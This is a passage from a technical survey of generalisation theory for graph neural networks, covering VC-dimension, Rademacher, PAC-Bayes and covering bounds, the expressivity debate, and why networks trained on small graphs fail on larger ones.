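The class sizes explain most of this. MCF-7 is a screen of compounds against breast cancer cells, listed as assay 83 in UCSB's *Chemical DataSets*. *Imbalanced Graph Classification with Multi-scale Oversampling Graph Neural Networks* (2024) lists a slightly smaller version, in which 1,959 of 25,550 compounds are active. Always answering "inactive" would be right for 92.3% of them, and the proportion in the larger version is probably similar. All the networks of width 64 scored between 91.7% and 92.3%, in training and in testing. They had apparently learned little more than to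 answer "inactive", and a constant answer has almost no gap between training and test accuracy on any dataset.

In the layer experiment, five-layer networks of width 64 reached only 92.1% training accuracy on MCF-7, whereas five-layer networks of width 16 reached 96.0% in the width experiment. A wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, so the shortfall must come from training, not capacity.

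Once the networks fit the training data, a gap between training and test error appeared. At width 256 the training error was 0.3% and the test error 6%, only a little better than the roughly 8% error from always giving the same answer. The gap of about 6 points is much smaller than the 45 points on ENZYMES, but a model on MCF-7 can hardly exceed 8% error without doing worse than a constant answer. For this reason the 2024 paper on imbalanced data scores models mainly by how well they find the rare active compounds. The small gap on MCF-7 is therefore weak evidence that networks generalise well despite a large VC dimension. It doesn't contradict the theorem either, because the theorem gives only an upper bound on the gap.

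### What an infinite VC dimension rules out

If a class of networks has infinite VC dimension, no number of training graphs guarantees low error on every distribution. For every N, the class shatters some set of 2N graphs. Suppose graphs are drawn uniformly from this set and each graph's label is fixed by a coin toss. Because the class shatters the set, some network in the class labels every graph correctly. But a learner with N training graphs has seen at most half of the set. Whatever method it uses, it is wrong on average half the time on the graphs it has not seen, so its expected error is at least 25%.

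However, the bad distribution depends on N and can consist of graphs far too large to occur in practice. For the star-counting network with N = 100, the construction above uses 200 graphs with more than 10^119 nodes each.

For any fixed distribution P over graphs with 0/1 features, the gap still shrinks to zero as the training sample grows. We can choose a size that at most 1% of graphs from P exceed. There are finitely many graphs up to that size, so the VC dimension on them is finite, and enough training graphs make the gap on them as small as desired. The larger graphs can add only about one percentage point. The same argument works with 0.1% or any smaller share. But because the VC dimension over graphs of all sizes is infinite, a user can't calculate a sufficient sample size without knowing something about P.

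Daniëls and Geerts conclude that graph networks may be inherently limited in how well they generalise. Their theorem supports this for guarantees that must cover all distributions and all sizes. It does not show that a network trained on small graphs will fail on larger ones, because the VC dimension concerns generalisation to new graphs from the training distribution.

Although its VC dimension is infinite, the star-counting network can sometimes generalise to larger graphs from one small training graph. Suppose the task is to decide whether a graph has a node with exactly five neighbours, and the training sample is a single star with five leaves, labelled 1. Only γ = 3 gives the right label for this star, and with that value the network solves the task on graphs of every size.

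A network with a small VC dimension can still fail on larger graphs. With a threshold added, the edge-counting layer has a VC dimension of only 3, but after training on graphs with four neighbours per node, it miscounted the edges of denser graphs.

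## Bounds that use the data, and whether expressivity hurts

A VC bound must hold for the worst set of graphs that the size limit allows. Rademacher complexity instead measures how flexible a class of networks is on the graphs in the training sample. Toss a coin for each of the N training graphs, label it +1 or −1 accordingly, and find the network whose outputs agree best with these random labels. The Rademacher complexity R is this best agreement, averaged over all outcomes σ of the coin tosses:

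R = average over σ of max over f of (1/N) Σ σᵢ × f(Gᵢ)

If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, R lies between 0 and 1. A class that can fit every labelling of the sample has R = 1. A network that uses only means gives the same output to every featureless graph without isolated nodes, so the best it can do is match the majority of the coin flips, which gives an R of about 0.08 on 100 such graphs.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class satisfies

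expected error ≤ margin loss on the sample + 2R + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2N) )

The margin loss counts a wrong answer as 1 and also penalises right answers that were nearly wrong. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 and the other label 0.4, the loss with a margin γ of 0.5 is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The R in this inequality is the complexity of the losses, which grows as γ shrinks. For N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the last term is about 0.04, so the bound depends mainly on R.

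### From graphs to trees

Garg and colleagues proved the first bound of this kind for message-passing networks. Their networks use the same weights in every layer. Each node predicts a probability, and the readout averages these predictions.

A node's prediction after L layers depends only on its computation tree. The root is the node itself, and the children of each node in the tree are its neighbours in the graph, for L levels below the root. In the path A–B–C with two layers, A's tree has B as its child and A and C as its grandchildren. Because the readout averages, a graph's output is the average prediction over its trees. This average cannot fit coin tosses better than single trees do on average, so the complexity on the graphs is at most the expected complexity on a sample with one random tree from each graph. The size of a tree depends on the number of layers and the number of neighbours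 each node has, so the bound does not depend on n.

The proof then works out how far the root's vector moves when the weights change slightly. Let d be the largest number of neighbours of any node. From one level of the tree to the next, this change is multiplied by at most Cd. C, which Garg and colleagues call the percolation complexity, combines the norm of the message weight matrix with the steepest slopes of the network's fixed functions. Over L levels, the changes add up to a factor of 1 + Cd + … + (Cd)^(L−1). With ten layers, this is below 2 if Cd is 1/2, exactly 10 if Cd is 1, and 1,023 if Cd is 2. If the factor is small, a small grid of weight settings approximates all the others, and the size of the grid limits R.

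The result has three regimes. The table omits constants, logarithms and the norms of the other weights. The last column gives the N at which the bound falls to 0.1 when the vectors have length r = 32, with d = 4, L = 3 and γ = 1.

| C × d | Bound on the gap | N for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | rd / (γ√N) | 1.6 million |
| Equal to 1 | rdL / (γ√N) | 15 million |
| Above 1 | rd√(rL) / (γ√N) | 157 million |

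The bound in the last regime does not grow exponentially with depth. The analysis assumes an activation that keeps the vectors bounded, such as the hyperbolic tangent, so the exponential factor enters only through a logarithm. Apart from the factor d, the three bounds match known ones for recurrent networks that read sequences of length L.

The 2018 VC bound on the gap for such a network is of order r³n/√N. With graphs of 30 nodes and r = 32, it falls to 0.1 only at about 10^14 graphs. The Rademacher bound reaches the same value with fewer graphs, by a factor of roughly a million or more, and it does not loosen as graphs grow if the number of neighbours stays fixed. It is still far from useful for a dataset as small as NCI1, and the omitted constants would raise the numbers in the table further. A social network with a few very popular members also has a large d, even if most members have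 few contacts.

Liao and colleagues (2021) refined this result with a PAC-Bayes argument, which compares a probability distribution over the weights fixed before training with one made by adding random noise to the trained weights. The further apart the two distributions are, the weaker the guarantee. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, the distance between them is at most the sum of the squared weights divided by 2s². If that sum is 100, the limit is 5,000 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 1. The noise must leave the network's outputs nearly unchanged for the proof to work, and disturbances from neighbours add up, so the number of neighbours matters here too. *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) improved the bounds further. On real datasets, Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, put Liao's bound at around 10^16 and their own at around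 10^4, but neither guarantees anything because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

A bound can also depend on the whole graph. *Rethinking Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) analyses two-layer graph convolutional networks, which take weighted averages over neighbours. Its bound grows in proportion to the number of non-zero entries in the matrix that determines which nodes exchange messages, so every added edge loosens it.

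### Covering the data with representative graphs

The VC argument treats two graphs that 1-WL can separate as entirely different, even if they differ in only one edge out of a thousand. If a network gives similar graphs similar outputs, a few graphs can represent many.

Suppose the pairs of graphs and labels fall into K cells, and within each cell a trained network's loss varies by less than ε. If no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ

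gap ≤ ε + M√( (2K log 2 + 2 log(1/δ)) / N )

With N = 10,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, a partition into 1,000 cells with no variation (ε = 0) gives a bound of 0.37. Merging them into 100 cells, which raises ε to 0.05, gives 0.17. Merging further, into 10 cells with ε = 0.5, gives 0.54. The best partition is between very fine and very coarse, and it depends on how one measures the distance between graphs. The covering number is the smallest number of representatives such that every graph lies within a given radius of one of them.

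Levie (2023) derived a generalisation bound for message-passing networks using the graphon-signal cut distance. A graphon is a function that is the limit of ever larger dense graphs, and the signal is the node features. Leaving features aside, two graphs are close if, after the best alignment, any two large groups of nodes have about the same density of edges between them in both graphs. For example, two random graphs of 1,000 nodes, each including every possible edge with probability 1/2, disagree on about half of all pairs of nodes. They are still very close in this distance, because any two large groups have about half the possible edges between them. Levie proved that the networks' outputs change at most in proportion to this distance, and that a finite set of graphs with features can approximate all the others to any chosen accuracy. The bound follows from these two facts.

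The cut distance still separates some graphs that message passing cannot, such as two triangles and a hexagon, so it calls for more representatives than necessary. Vasileiou, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2024), in *Covered Forest*, used distances that match what the networks compute. For featureless graphs of equal size they took the tree distance:

distance(G, H) = min over S of ‖A × S − S × B‖

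A and B are the adjacency matrices of G and H. The matrix S assigns each node of G in fractions to the nodes of H, and each of its rows and columns sums to 1. The norm is the largest absolute value of the sum of the entries in any chosen set of rows and columns. For the two triangles and the hexagon, let every entry of S be 1/6. Each node has two neighbours, so every entry of AS and SB is 2/6, and the distance is zero.

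For graphs with features and a limited number of neighbours, they defined a forest distance. It takes the computation trees of all nodes in each graph, pads them with nodes of feature 0 until they have the same shape, and adds up the differences in features under the best matching. With feature 1 everywhere and trees of depth one, the distance between the three-node path and the triangle is 2, because every root in the triangle has two children while the two end nodes of the path have one each. The forest distance equals the Tree Mover's Distance, which Chuang and Jegelka defined in 2022, and it is zero exactly when L rounds of 1-WL cannot separate the graphs.

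If the radius is zero, every distinguishable graph needs its own representative, and the result is essentially Morris and colleagues' VC-dimension bound. How much a larger radius helps depends on the kind of graph. For featureless graphs in general, a radius of 40 provably reduces the number of representatives by a factor of 11. For large binary trees in which every node has either no children or two, the factor is about 8,900. In their survey, Vasileiou and colleagues call these covering bounds significantly tighter than Levie's, which they expected because the space of graphs is much narrower.

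*Covered Forest* also compares the forest-distance bound with the gap between training and test loss for three-layer GINs:

| Dataset | Measured gap | Bound, best radius | Bound, radius 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.344 | 0.705 | 0.946 |
| NCI1 | 0.053 | 0.060 | 0.079 |
| ogbg-molhiv | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| MCF-7H | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

These bounds are far closer to the measured gaps than any others in this section, and they rank the four datasets correctly. But they are not strict guarantees, because the constant that links distance to output is estimated from the outputs of randomly initialised networks. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the inequality. Three rounds of 1-WL separate 4,039 graphs in NCI1, more than an 80% training split contains. With that many representatives, the square-root term is about 1.8 times M. The average training loss was 0.535, so M is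 at least that, and the bound at radius 0 should be close to 1 or higher, but the reported value is 0.079. The measured gap on NCI1 also varied by 0.151 between runs, almost three times its mean.

The forest-distance bounds apply only when features come from a finite list. Rauchwerger, Jegelka and Levie (2025) allow real-valued features in *Generalization, Expressivity, and Universality of Graph Neural Networks on Attributed Graphs*, but they prove only that a finite cover exists and do not give its size.

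### The case that expressivity hurts

More expressive networks have a larger VC dimension, and so a weaker guarantee. Carrasco, Deberaldini Netto and colleagues (2025), in *Rademacher Meets Colors*, made the same argument with Rademacher complexity. If the N training graphs fall into p classes that the network cannot separate internally, and outputs lie between −1 and 1, then

R ≤ √(p/N)

The network must give one output to a whole class, so most of the coin tosses within the class cancel. With 100 graphs in four classes of 25, the numbers of heads and tails in each class differ by about 4 on average. The best agreement is about 16/100 = 0.16, and the bound is 0.2. If all 100 graphs are distinguishable, the bound is 1. The result holds for any architecture paired with the colouring test that limits which graphs it can distinguish. Carrasco and colleagues also showed that if the number of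 graphs in each class changes slightly, the complexity R changes by at most the sum of these changes divided by N.

They conclude that more expressive networks generalise worse. But they compare only upper bounds, and they left experiments to future work. The comparison also shows little on the usual benchmarks. On the full NCI1 dataset, √(p/N) is already 0.99 after three rounds of 1-WL, and a network that works on pairs or triples of nodes could raise it only to 1.

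Maskey and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks can fit random labels by training a four-layer GIN on three datasets, BZR, MUTAGENICITY and NCI109, with between 0% and 100% of the training labels replaced by random ones. The networks reached 99% training accuracy at every noise level, while test accuracy fell to chance as the labels became entirely random. On these datasets, R for the unrestricted class is therefore close to 1, and the inequality guarantees nothing. Yet the same networks predict well above chance when trained on the true labels, so whether they generalise depends on the labels as well as on the class.

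### When expressivity widens the margin

In *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024) use the margin between classes to take the labels into account. They represent each graph as a point, for example by listing how many nodes have each 1-WL colour. Suppose all points lie in a ball of radius r and a flat boundary separates the two classes, with every point at least a distance λ, the margin, from the boundary. The VC dimension of classifiers with this margin is of order r²/λ², however many coordinates the points have. With r = 1, r²/λ² is 100 for a margin of 0.1 and 25 for a margin of 0.2.

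Extra expressivity can therefore help or hurt, depending on how it changes the distances between graphs. Franks and colleagues extend 1-WL so that the initial colours also record whether a node belongs to a copy of a chosen small graph, such as a triangle. For one kernel method based on 1-WL, they prove that the margin grows if the smallest increase in squared distance between graphs of different classes exceeds the largest increase between graphs of the same class. They also construct pairs of graphs that the added information brings closer together.

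In one of their examples, 1-WL can tell any two graphs apart after one round, but no linear boundary separates the two classes. On graphs of 16 to 128 nodes, the 1-WL classifier scored about 47% on new graphs and message-passing networks scored 48 to 49%, no better than guessing. With the chosen subgraph added, both scored 100% at every size, and the margin of the 1-WL classifier was 0.006 at 16 nodes and 0.062 at 128.

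Results on real datasets were mixed. The table compares the 1-WL classifier with a version whose colours also record membership in cycles of three and four nodes:

| Dataset | Test accuracy, 1-WL | With cycles | Margin, 1-WL | With cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 34.1% | 40.6% | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| MUTAG | 83.7% | 84.7% | 0.073 | 0.065 |
| PROTEINS | 68.1% | 65.2% | 0.090 | 0.056 |
| PTC_FM | 55.7% | 56.3% | 0.196 | 0.188 |
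| PTC_MR | 54.2% | 55.5% | 0.296 | 0.121 |

Only the changes on ENZYMES and PROTEINS are clearly larger than the variation between runs. The change was a gain on ENZYMES and a loss on PROTEINS, but the margin shrank on both, so a wider margin cannot explain the gain. The theorem also assumes that a flat boundary separates the classes, but on the 1-WL features the classifiers reached only 67 to 90% accuracy even on the training graphs. On PROTEINS, a different kernel that separates exactly the same graphs as 1-WL scored 73.9%. How a method compares graphs mattered more there than which graphs it could separate.

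For the theory to apply, training must also find a wide margin. Franks and colleagues proved that training does this for message-passing networks without non-linear activations, if the data are separable and training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. The question is open for ordinary networks.

### When labels follow structure

Maskey and colleagues replace the margin with an assumption about the labels: graphs that are close under some distance probably have the same label. Their distances are versions of the Tree Mover's Distance, each with the extra information that a particular kind of expressive network receives, such as the number of short cycles through each node. Their bound has the form

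test error ≤ margin loss on the training graphs + complexity / N^(2α) + constant × ξ

where α is below 1/4 and ξ is the distance from the most remote test graph to its nearest training graph. More training graphs reduce the complexity term, though more slowly than 1/√N. They reduce ξ only if some of them lie closer to the test graphs.

Extra features can only increase the distance between two graphs. Suppose the labels depend on cycles of up to four nodes, and a test graph has as many of these cycles as a training graph but more seven-node cycles. A network that receives counts of longer cycles may treat the two graphs differently, although they probably have the same label. The bound is therefore larger for a network that receives more information than the labels depend on. A network that receives less has the same ξ as one that receives exactly the right amount, but it may not fit the training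 labels.

To test this, they generated 3,000 random graphs of 35 to 55 nodes. The label recorded whether a graph had more short cycles than the median graph, counting cycles of three and four nodes in its cycle basis, a minimal set of cycles from which all others can be combined. There were three ways of generating graphs: with equal probability for every edge, by attaching new nodes preferentially to well-connected ones, and with dense blocks. The table gives test accuracy in percent for one-layer networks after the full training run, in order of increasing expressivity:

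| Network | Equal probability | Preferential | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 84.9 | 76.2 | 95.1 |
| With cycle counts up to 3 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 96.0 |
| With cycle counts up to 4 | 97.9 | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| With cycle counts up to 7 (8 in the last two columns) | 96.6 | 98.9 | 97.8 |
| Subgraph network | 86.2 | 75.5 | 95.4 |
| Local network on pairs | 85.4 | 74.7 | 96.1 |
| Local "folklore" network on pairs | 84.5 | 77.3 | 95.7 |

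Counting longer cycles than the labels required reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points, as the theory predicts, but the experiment gives little support to the broader claim that expressivity hurts. The most expressive network did slightly worse than plain message passing on the first type of graph and slightly better on the other two. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs.

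The best network also had an unusual advantage, since its input included the counts that defined the labels. On the first type of graph, a network given ordinary counts of all cycles of up to four nodes, instead of those in the cycle basis, scored only 84.9%. The theorem does not explain why plain message passing did so much worse than the best network, because both fitted about 99% of the training labels, and for equal training loss the bound for the plain network is no larger.

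On the real datasets, the accuracy of GINs with one, three and five layers fell as test graphs got further from the training set. This supports the role of ξ, although Maskey and colleagues describe their bounds as qualitative guidelines. In practice, one often does not know which distance the labels follow. *Towards Bridging Generalization and Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Geerts and colleagues, 2025) studies a related trade-off between how tightly graphs of one class cluster and how far apart the classes lie.

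Together, these results do not support a general rule that more expressive networks generalise worse. Generalisation depends more on whether the added information relates to the labels.

### What no training method can beat

All the bounds so far are upper bounds, which show how many training graphs are enough. A minimax lower bound limits how small any method can make its worst-case error. Ghasemi and Pishro-Nik (2026), in *Minimax Sample Complexity of Graph Neural Networks*, analysed ReLU message-passing networks trained on N examples with q input features. For arbitrary graphs, they found a worst-case generalisation error of order √(log q / N), which falls with N at the same rate as for feedforward networks.

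Predicting the labels of nodes within one known graph can be much harder. If neighbours mostly share labels and the graph has bottlenecks that slow the spread of information between its parts, the lower bound is of order q / log N. Increasing N from 10,000 to 1,000,000 labelled nodes reduces √(log q / N) by a factor of ten, but q / log N by only a third. A plausible reason is that a labelled node in a tightly connected group adds little if its neighbours already have labels.

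Ghasemi and Pishro-Nik tested both rates on a citation network, 50,000-node samples of a product network and of Reddit, and two synthetic datasets. The three real graphs all had bottlenecks of this kind, and their errors fell at a rate consistent with q / log N. The synthetic worst case followed √(log q / N). Such experiments can check only how fast the error falls, because the constants are unknown and q / log N exceeds 1 for any realistic number of features.

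### Where the new graphs come from

Like the VC bounds, nearly all the newer upper bounds assume that training and test graphs come from the same distribution. The bound of Garg and colleagues does not depend on the number of nodes n, but it covers a graph of a million nodes only if the training distribution produces such graphs. A covering bound uses the training graphs in each cell to estimate the loss there, and a much larger graph may lie in a cell with no training graphs.

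The bound of Maskey and colleagues is an exception, since it allows any test graphs and accounts for their remoteness through ξ. But the underlying distance grows with the difference in size. For a path of 30 nodes and one of 300, with feature 1 at every node, padding the shorter path with 270 nodes of feature 0 already makes the forest distance at least 270, although 93% of the nodes in the shorter path and 99% in the longer one have two neighbours. Whether the paths should count as similar depends on the task. A network that counts nodes must produce very different outputs for them, while one that detects whether any node has three neighbours must produce the same output.

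## Why a change in local structure breaks transfer to larger graphs

The forest distance between a 30-node path and a 300-node path is large, although almost all their nodes have the same surroundings. Yehudai and colleagues compare graphs of different sizes by their nodes' surroundings to explain why networks trained on small graphs can fail on large ones. Vasileiou and colleagues point out that even defining the generalisation gap is difficult here, because the training and test graphs come from different distributions.

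### What a d-pattern records

The d-pattern of a node is what d layers of message passing can find out about it. The definition is recursive:

- The 0-pattern of a node is its feature.
- For d of 1 or more, the d-pattern consists of the node's own (d−1)-pattern and, for each (d−1)-pattern that occurs among its neighbours, the number of neighbours that have it.

A d-pattern holds the same information as the node's 1-WL colour after d rounds. Without features, the 1-pattern is the number of neighbours, and the 2-pattern adds how many neighbours each neighbour has. A path of five nodes has three 2-patterns, and a path of 100 nodes has the same three in different proportions:

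| Node | Neighbours | Neighbours of those neighbours | Share in path of 5 | Share in path of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 1 | 2 | 40% | 2% |
| Next to an end | 2 | 1 and 2 | 40% | 2% |
| Any other | 2 | 2 and 2 | 20% | 96% |

A path of 2d + 1 nodes contains every d-pattern of every longer path. In stars, however, patterns can change with size. A leaf has the same 1-pattern in a star with five leaves as in one with 100, because it has one neighbour in both. But its 2-pattern includes the centre's number of neighbours, so the two stars have no 2-pattern in common.

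In a random graph where each possible edge is present with probability 0.3, the mean number of neighbours is about 15 at 50 nodes and 45 at 150 nodes. Fewer than one node in a thousand has more than 25 neighbours in the smaller graph, and fewer than one in a thousand has under 28 in the larger. If a network is trained on graphs of the smaller size, almost no node in the larger graph has a 1-pattern that appeared in training.

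### From unseen patterns to wrong answers

Yehudai and colleagues turn this mismatch into a theorem about failure, in four steps:

1. A network with d message-passing layers gives the same output to all nodes with the same d-pattern.
2. For any finite list of d-patterns and any choice of an output for each, some network returns exactly those outputs. It needs d message-passing layers and two more that act on each node separately.
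3. Suppose that the small and the large graphs come from two finite collections, and that some network with d layers solves the task on both. Suppose also that every large graph has at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in the small graphs.
4. Then a network with at most three extra layers is right on every small graph and wrong on every large one, by as much as one likes.

The first step restates the 1-WL limit. For the second, the network computes, for each kind of neighbour and each k up to the largest number of neighbours N, whether the node has exactly k neighbours of that kind. ReLU units can do this because a weighted sum of N of them can take any chosen values at the numbers 1 to N. After d layers each pattern has its own vector, and a feedforward network can map finitely many distinct vectors to any chosen outputs. If all nodes have the same feature, the construction may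 need up to (N + 1)^d units per layer. For N = 25, that is 26 units at d = 1 and 17,576 at d = 3.

The last step uses the freedom from the second step to add one coordinate to the node vectors of the network that solves the task. On d-patterns from the small graphs, the new network copies the old vector and sets the extra coordinate to 0. On unseen patterns, it sets the extra coordinate to 1. A sum readout then counts the nodes with unseen patterns, and the final layer multiplies this count by a very large number and adds it to the answer. The count is zero on every small graph, so the answers there don't change.

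Edge counting needs much less machinery. Let each node compute its number of neighbours, k, and max(0, k − 25), let the readout sum both over all nodes, and let the network return

½ × (sum of k) − (c/2) × (sum of max(0, k − 25))

If no node in the training graphs has more than 25 neighbours, the second sum is always 0 and the answer is right for every c. On a graph of 150 nodes with 45 neighbours each, which has 3,375 edges, the network returns 3,375 − 1,500c, which is right only if c = 0. The training loss does not depend on c, so gradient descent leaves c at its random starting value.

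For node-level tasks, the theorem also covers patterns that are rare in training but common in testing. A network can be wrong on exactly the nodes with those patterns, so its error can be low in training and high in testing. In the path example, a network that is wrong only on the nodes in the last row of the table has an error of 20% on paths of five nodes and 96% on paths of 100.

### Whether training finds the bad solutions

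The theorem shows that there are solutions that fail on large graphs, which is a weak result for a flexible class of networks. Any class that can fit arbitrary labels also contains networks that fit the training data perfectly and are wrong on every new graph of the same size. In Maskey and colleagues' experiment, GINs could fit random labels, yet they predicted well above chance when trained on the true labels. The theorem matters in practice only if training tends to reach the solutions that fail on large graphs.

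*Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues, 2023) proves that a simple network can learn to use edges that are irrelevant to the label. The network is a classifier with a single linear layer, a sum readout and no constant term, and the true label depends only on the sum of the node features. The network could ignore the edges by setting the weight on neighbours, w₂, to zero. But if every node in the training graphs has r neighbours, gradient descent converges to w₂ = r × w₁, where w₁ is the weight on the node's own feature. The edge-counting layer in the first section showed the same ratio after training on graphs with four neighbours per node, with w₁ = 1/9 and w₂ = 4/9.

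This solution still classifies correctly on test graphs where every node has the same number of neighbours, s. The network's score is then (1 + r × s) × w₁ times the sum of the features, and because the factor in brackets is positive, the score always has the right sign. That factor does matter for edge counting, which needs the size of the output as well as its sign. When nodes have different numbers of neighbours, classification can also be wrong. Suppose r = 4, and a test graph consists of five mutually joined nodes with feature −1 and ten isolated nodes with feature 1. The sum is 5, so the label is positive. But each joined node counts 17 times as much as an isolated one, so the score is (10 − 85) × w₁, which is negative. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that for some pairs of training and test distributions, the test error is at least 25% even with infinitely many training graphs.

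For networks with several non-linear layers, the evidence is experimental. Yehudai and colleagues labelled random graphs using the output of a "teacher" network with random weights, then trained a "student" network with the same number of layers and twice the width to reproduce the labels. Some setting of the student's weights therefore gives the correct labels on graphs of every size. The training graphs had 40 to 50 nodes and edge probability 0.3, and the student's error on held-out graphs of the same kind was effectively zero in every experiment.

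At the same edge probability, the error rose when the test graphs grew to 150 nodes and kept rising up to 500 nodes. When the edge probability fell as the graphs grew, so that the number of neighbours stayed constant, the students did far better on larger graphs. The sum readout still combined up to three times as many node vectors, so the larger total was not the main cause of the failure. In another test, with 100-node graphs and edge probabilities from 0.05 to 0.5, the error was lowest at 0.15, where nodes have about as many neighbours as in training.

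The same contrast appeared in other tasks. The table gives the errors of three-layer networks on graphs of 100 nodes:

| Task | Sum network, probability 0.3 | Sum network, 0.15 | GIN, 0.3 | GIN, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's output per node | 3,500 | 0.02 | 1,384 | 0.96 |
| Number of neighbours | 348 | 0.0012 | 73 | 0.33 |
| Teacher's output per graph | 18,000 | 0.04 | 5,487 | 0.04 |
| Number of edges | 1.8 million | 5.1 | 420,000 | 6.7 |

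The paper describes the errors both as squared and as relative to the right answer, but only the squared reading gives plausible numbers. The square root of 1.8 million is about 1,340, and these graphs have 1,485 edges on average, so the typical miscount was nearly as large as the count. When the numbers of neighbours matched, the miscount was two or three edges. For most of the large errors, the standard deviation across runs exceeded the mean, so some runs failed much worse than others.

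Edge counting failed for the same reason on graphs grown by preferential attachment, where each new node links to four existing ones and favours those with many links. As these graphs grow, the average number of neighbours hardly changes, but the largest number keeps rising. Networks with two and three layers, trained on graphs of 10 to 50 nodes, miscounted more and more as the graphs grew to 500 nodes.

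Adding layers made the problem worse, as expected from the stars, which share a 1-pattern but no 2-pattern. On the task of predicting the size of the largest clique, with test graphs denser than the training graphs, the squared error rose from 402 with one layer to 2,325 with three. With the density corrected, it rose only from 96 to 119. Student networks trained on graphs of up to 200 nodes also failed on graphs of 50, so the cause is the mismatch in local structure, not size itself.

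In the small edge-counting formula above, a penalty on squared weights would push c towards 0, the correct value, but the student networks trained with such a penalty still failed. Penalising the absolute values of the weights helped in at least one case. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) trained a network on eight paths of two or three nodes. The network, which takes minima over neighbours, learned an almost exact shortest-path step with this penalty and had lower error on larger graphs than without it.

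Labelled examples help more directly, because they supply the missing patterns. Adding one labelled 100-node graph to the training sample reduced the squared error in edge counting from 1.9 million to 679, and adding ten reduced it to 43.

### Seven real datasets

Yehudai and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on the smallest half of the graphs in each of seven datasets and tested them on the largest tenth. Four datasets contain molecules or proteins, and the other three contain small pieces of social networks. The pattern distance in the table compares the most common 2-patterns in the small and large graphs. It is 0 if these patterns occur equally often in both groups and 1 if the groups have none in common. The next three columns give accuracies in percent, and the last gives the share of the more common class among the large graphs.

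| Dataset | Pattern distance | Small graphs | Large graphs | Large, after pattern pretraining | Commoner class, large graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 1.00 | 56.5 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 65.0 |
| Twitch | 1.00 | 69.7 | 60.5 | 64.5 | 58.1 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.99 | 63.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 55.6 |
| PROTEINS | 0.48 | 75.4 | 76.0 | 84.7 | 90.2 |
| NCI1 | 0.16 | 75.5 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 80.8 |
| NCI109 | 0.16 | 78.4 | 68.9 | 74.8 | 78.6 |
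| D&D | 0.15 | 71.1 | 76.3 | 74.9 | 79.7 |
| Average | | 70.0 | 63.5 | 67.5 | |

Accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points on five datasets, and the average fell from 70.0% to 63.5%. But the pattern distance predicts these drops poorly. NCI1 and NCI109 lost more accuracy than IMDB-BINARY, although their distance is 0.16 and IMDB-BINARY's is 0.99. D&D has the smallest distance and, as expected, its accuracy did not drop, but accuracy on PROTEINS did not drop either, and its distance is 0.48.

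Class proportions also change with graph size, which makes the accuracies hard to interpret. On Deezer, 55.2% of the small graphs belong to one class, so an accuracy of 56.5% is barely better than always predicting that class. The same class makes up only 35.0% of the large graphs, so a network that had learned almost nothing about structure could show most of the fall to 41.1%. On PROTEINS, one class grows from 42% of the small graphs to 90% of the large ones, and on D&D from 35% to 80%. A network that had linked this class to size could gain from the shift, which may be why accuracy did not fall on these two datasets. But NCI1 has a similar shift, from 38% to 81%, and accuracy there fell by nearly ten percentage points.

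Yehudai and colleagues propose pattern pretraining as a remedy. For every node, they unroll its surroundings into a computation tree and count the nodes with each feature at each level. They first train the network to predict these counts on small and large graphs together, which needs no labels. They then freeze the network and train only a final classifier on the labelled small graphs. This raised the average accuracy on large graphs to 67.5%, with gains on six datasets and a small loss on D&D. Learning both tasks at once gave 63.6%, and none of the other auxiliary tasks they tried raised the average. In the synthetic experiments, pretraining reduced the student's error on the teacher's labels, but edge counting failed as badly as before.

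### Cycles of every length share their patterns

Cycles are a hard case for this account. All nodes in featureless cycles have the same 1-WL colour, so a cycle of three nodes and one of a million have the same single d-pattern for every d. The theorem on unseen patterns therefore does not apply when only the cycle's length changes.

For node-level tasks, identical local patterns help a network generalise to larger graphs. If some d-layer network solves the task, a d-layer network that is correct on the nodes of one cycle is correct on the nodes of every cycle.

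Graph-level tasks can fail to transfer even when the larger graphs contain no unseen local patterns. With a sum readout, a cycle of n nodes produces n times the same vector, so on cycles longer than those in training, the function after the readout receives totals that did not occur in training. For example, a network trained to count nodes on cycles of up to 50 nodes could return t − c × max(0, t − 50) for a total of t. This is correct on the training cycles for any c, but on longer cycles only if c = 0. With a mean or maximum readout, the output is the same for every cycle, and no training can make it depend on the length.

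This case has practical importance because ring sizes matter in chemistry. In *Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data*, Li, Koutra and Yan (2023) use it to argue that d-patterns miss an important change in biological graphs, because larger molecules and proteins contain longer cycles. On their five datasets, the distribution of the number of neighbours hardly depends on graph size. It differs only 10 to 15% more between graphs of different sizes than between graphs of similar size.

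### The spectral account

Li and colleagues use eigenvalues to study graph size. A graph convolutional network multiplies the node vectors in each layer by a matrix that averages over neighbours. An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches some particular vector. This matrix has n eigenvalues, all between −1 and 1 whatever the size of the graph. For a triangle they are 1, 0 and 0, and for a hexagon they are 1, 2/3, 2/3, 0, 0 and −1/3. The eigenvalues therefore reflect differences in cycle length that d-patterns miss.

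They measured the distance between two graphs' eigenvalue distributions as the least movement of probability mass needed to turn one into the other. On average, this distance was 2.6 to 3.1 times as large between graphs of different sizes as between graphs of similar size. They conclude that the vectors a network computes must therefore vary with graph size, which makes transfer harder.

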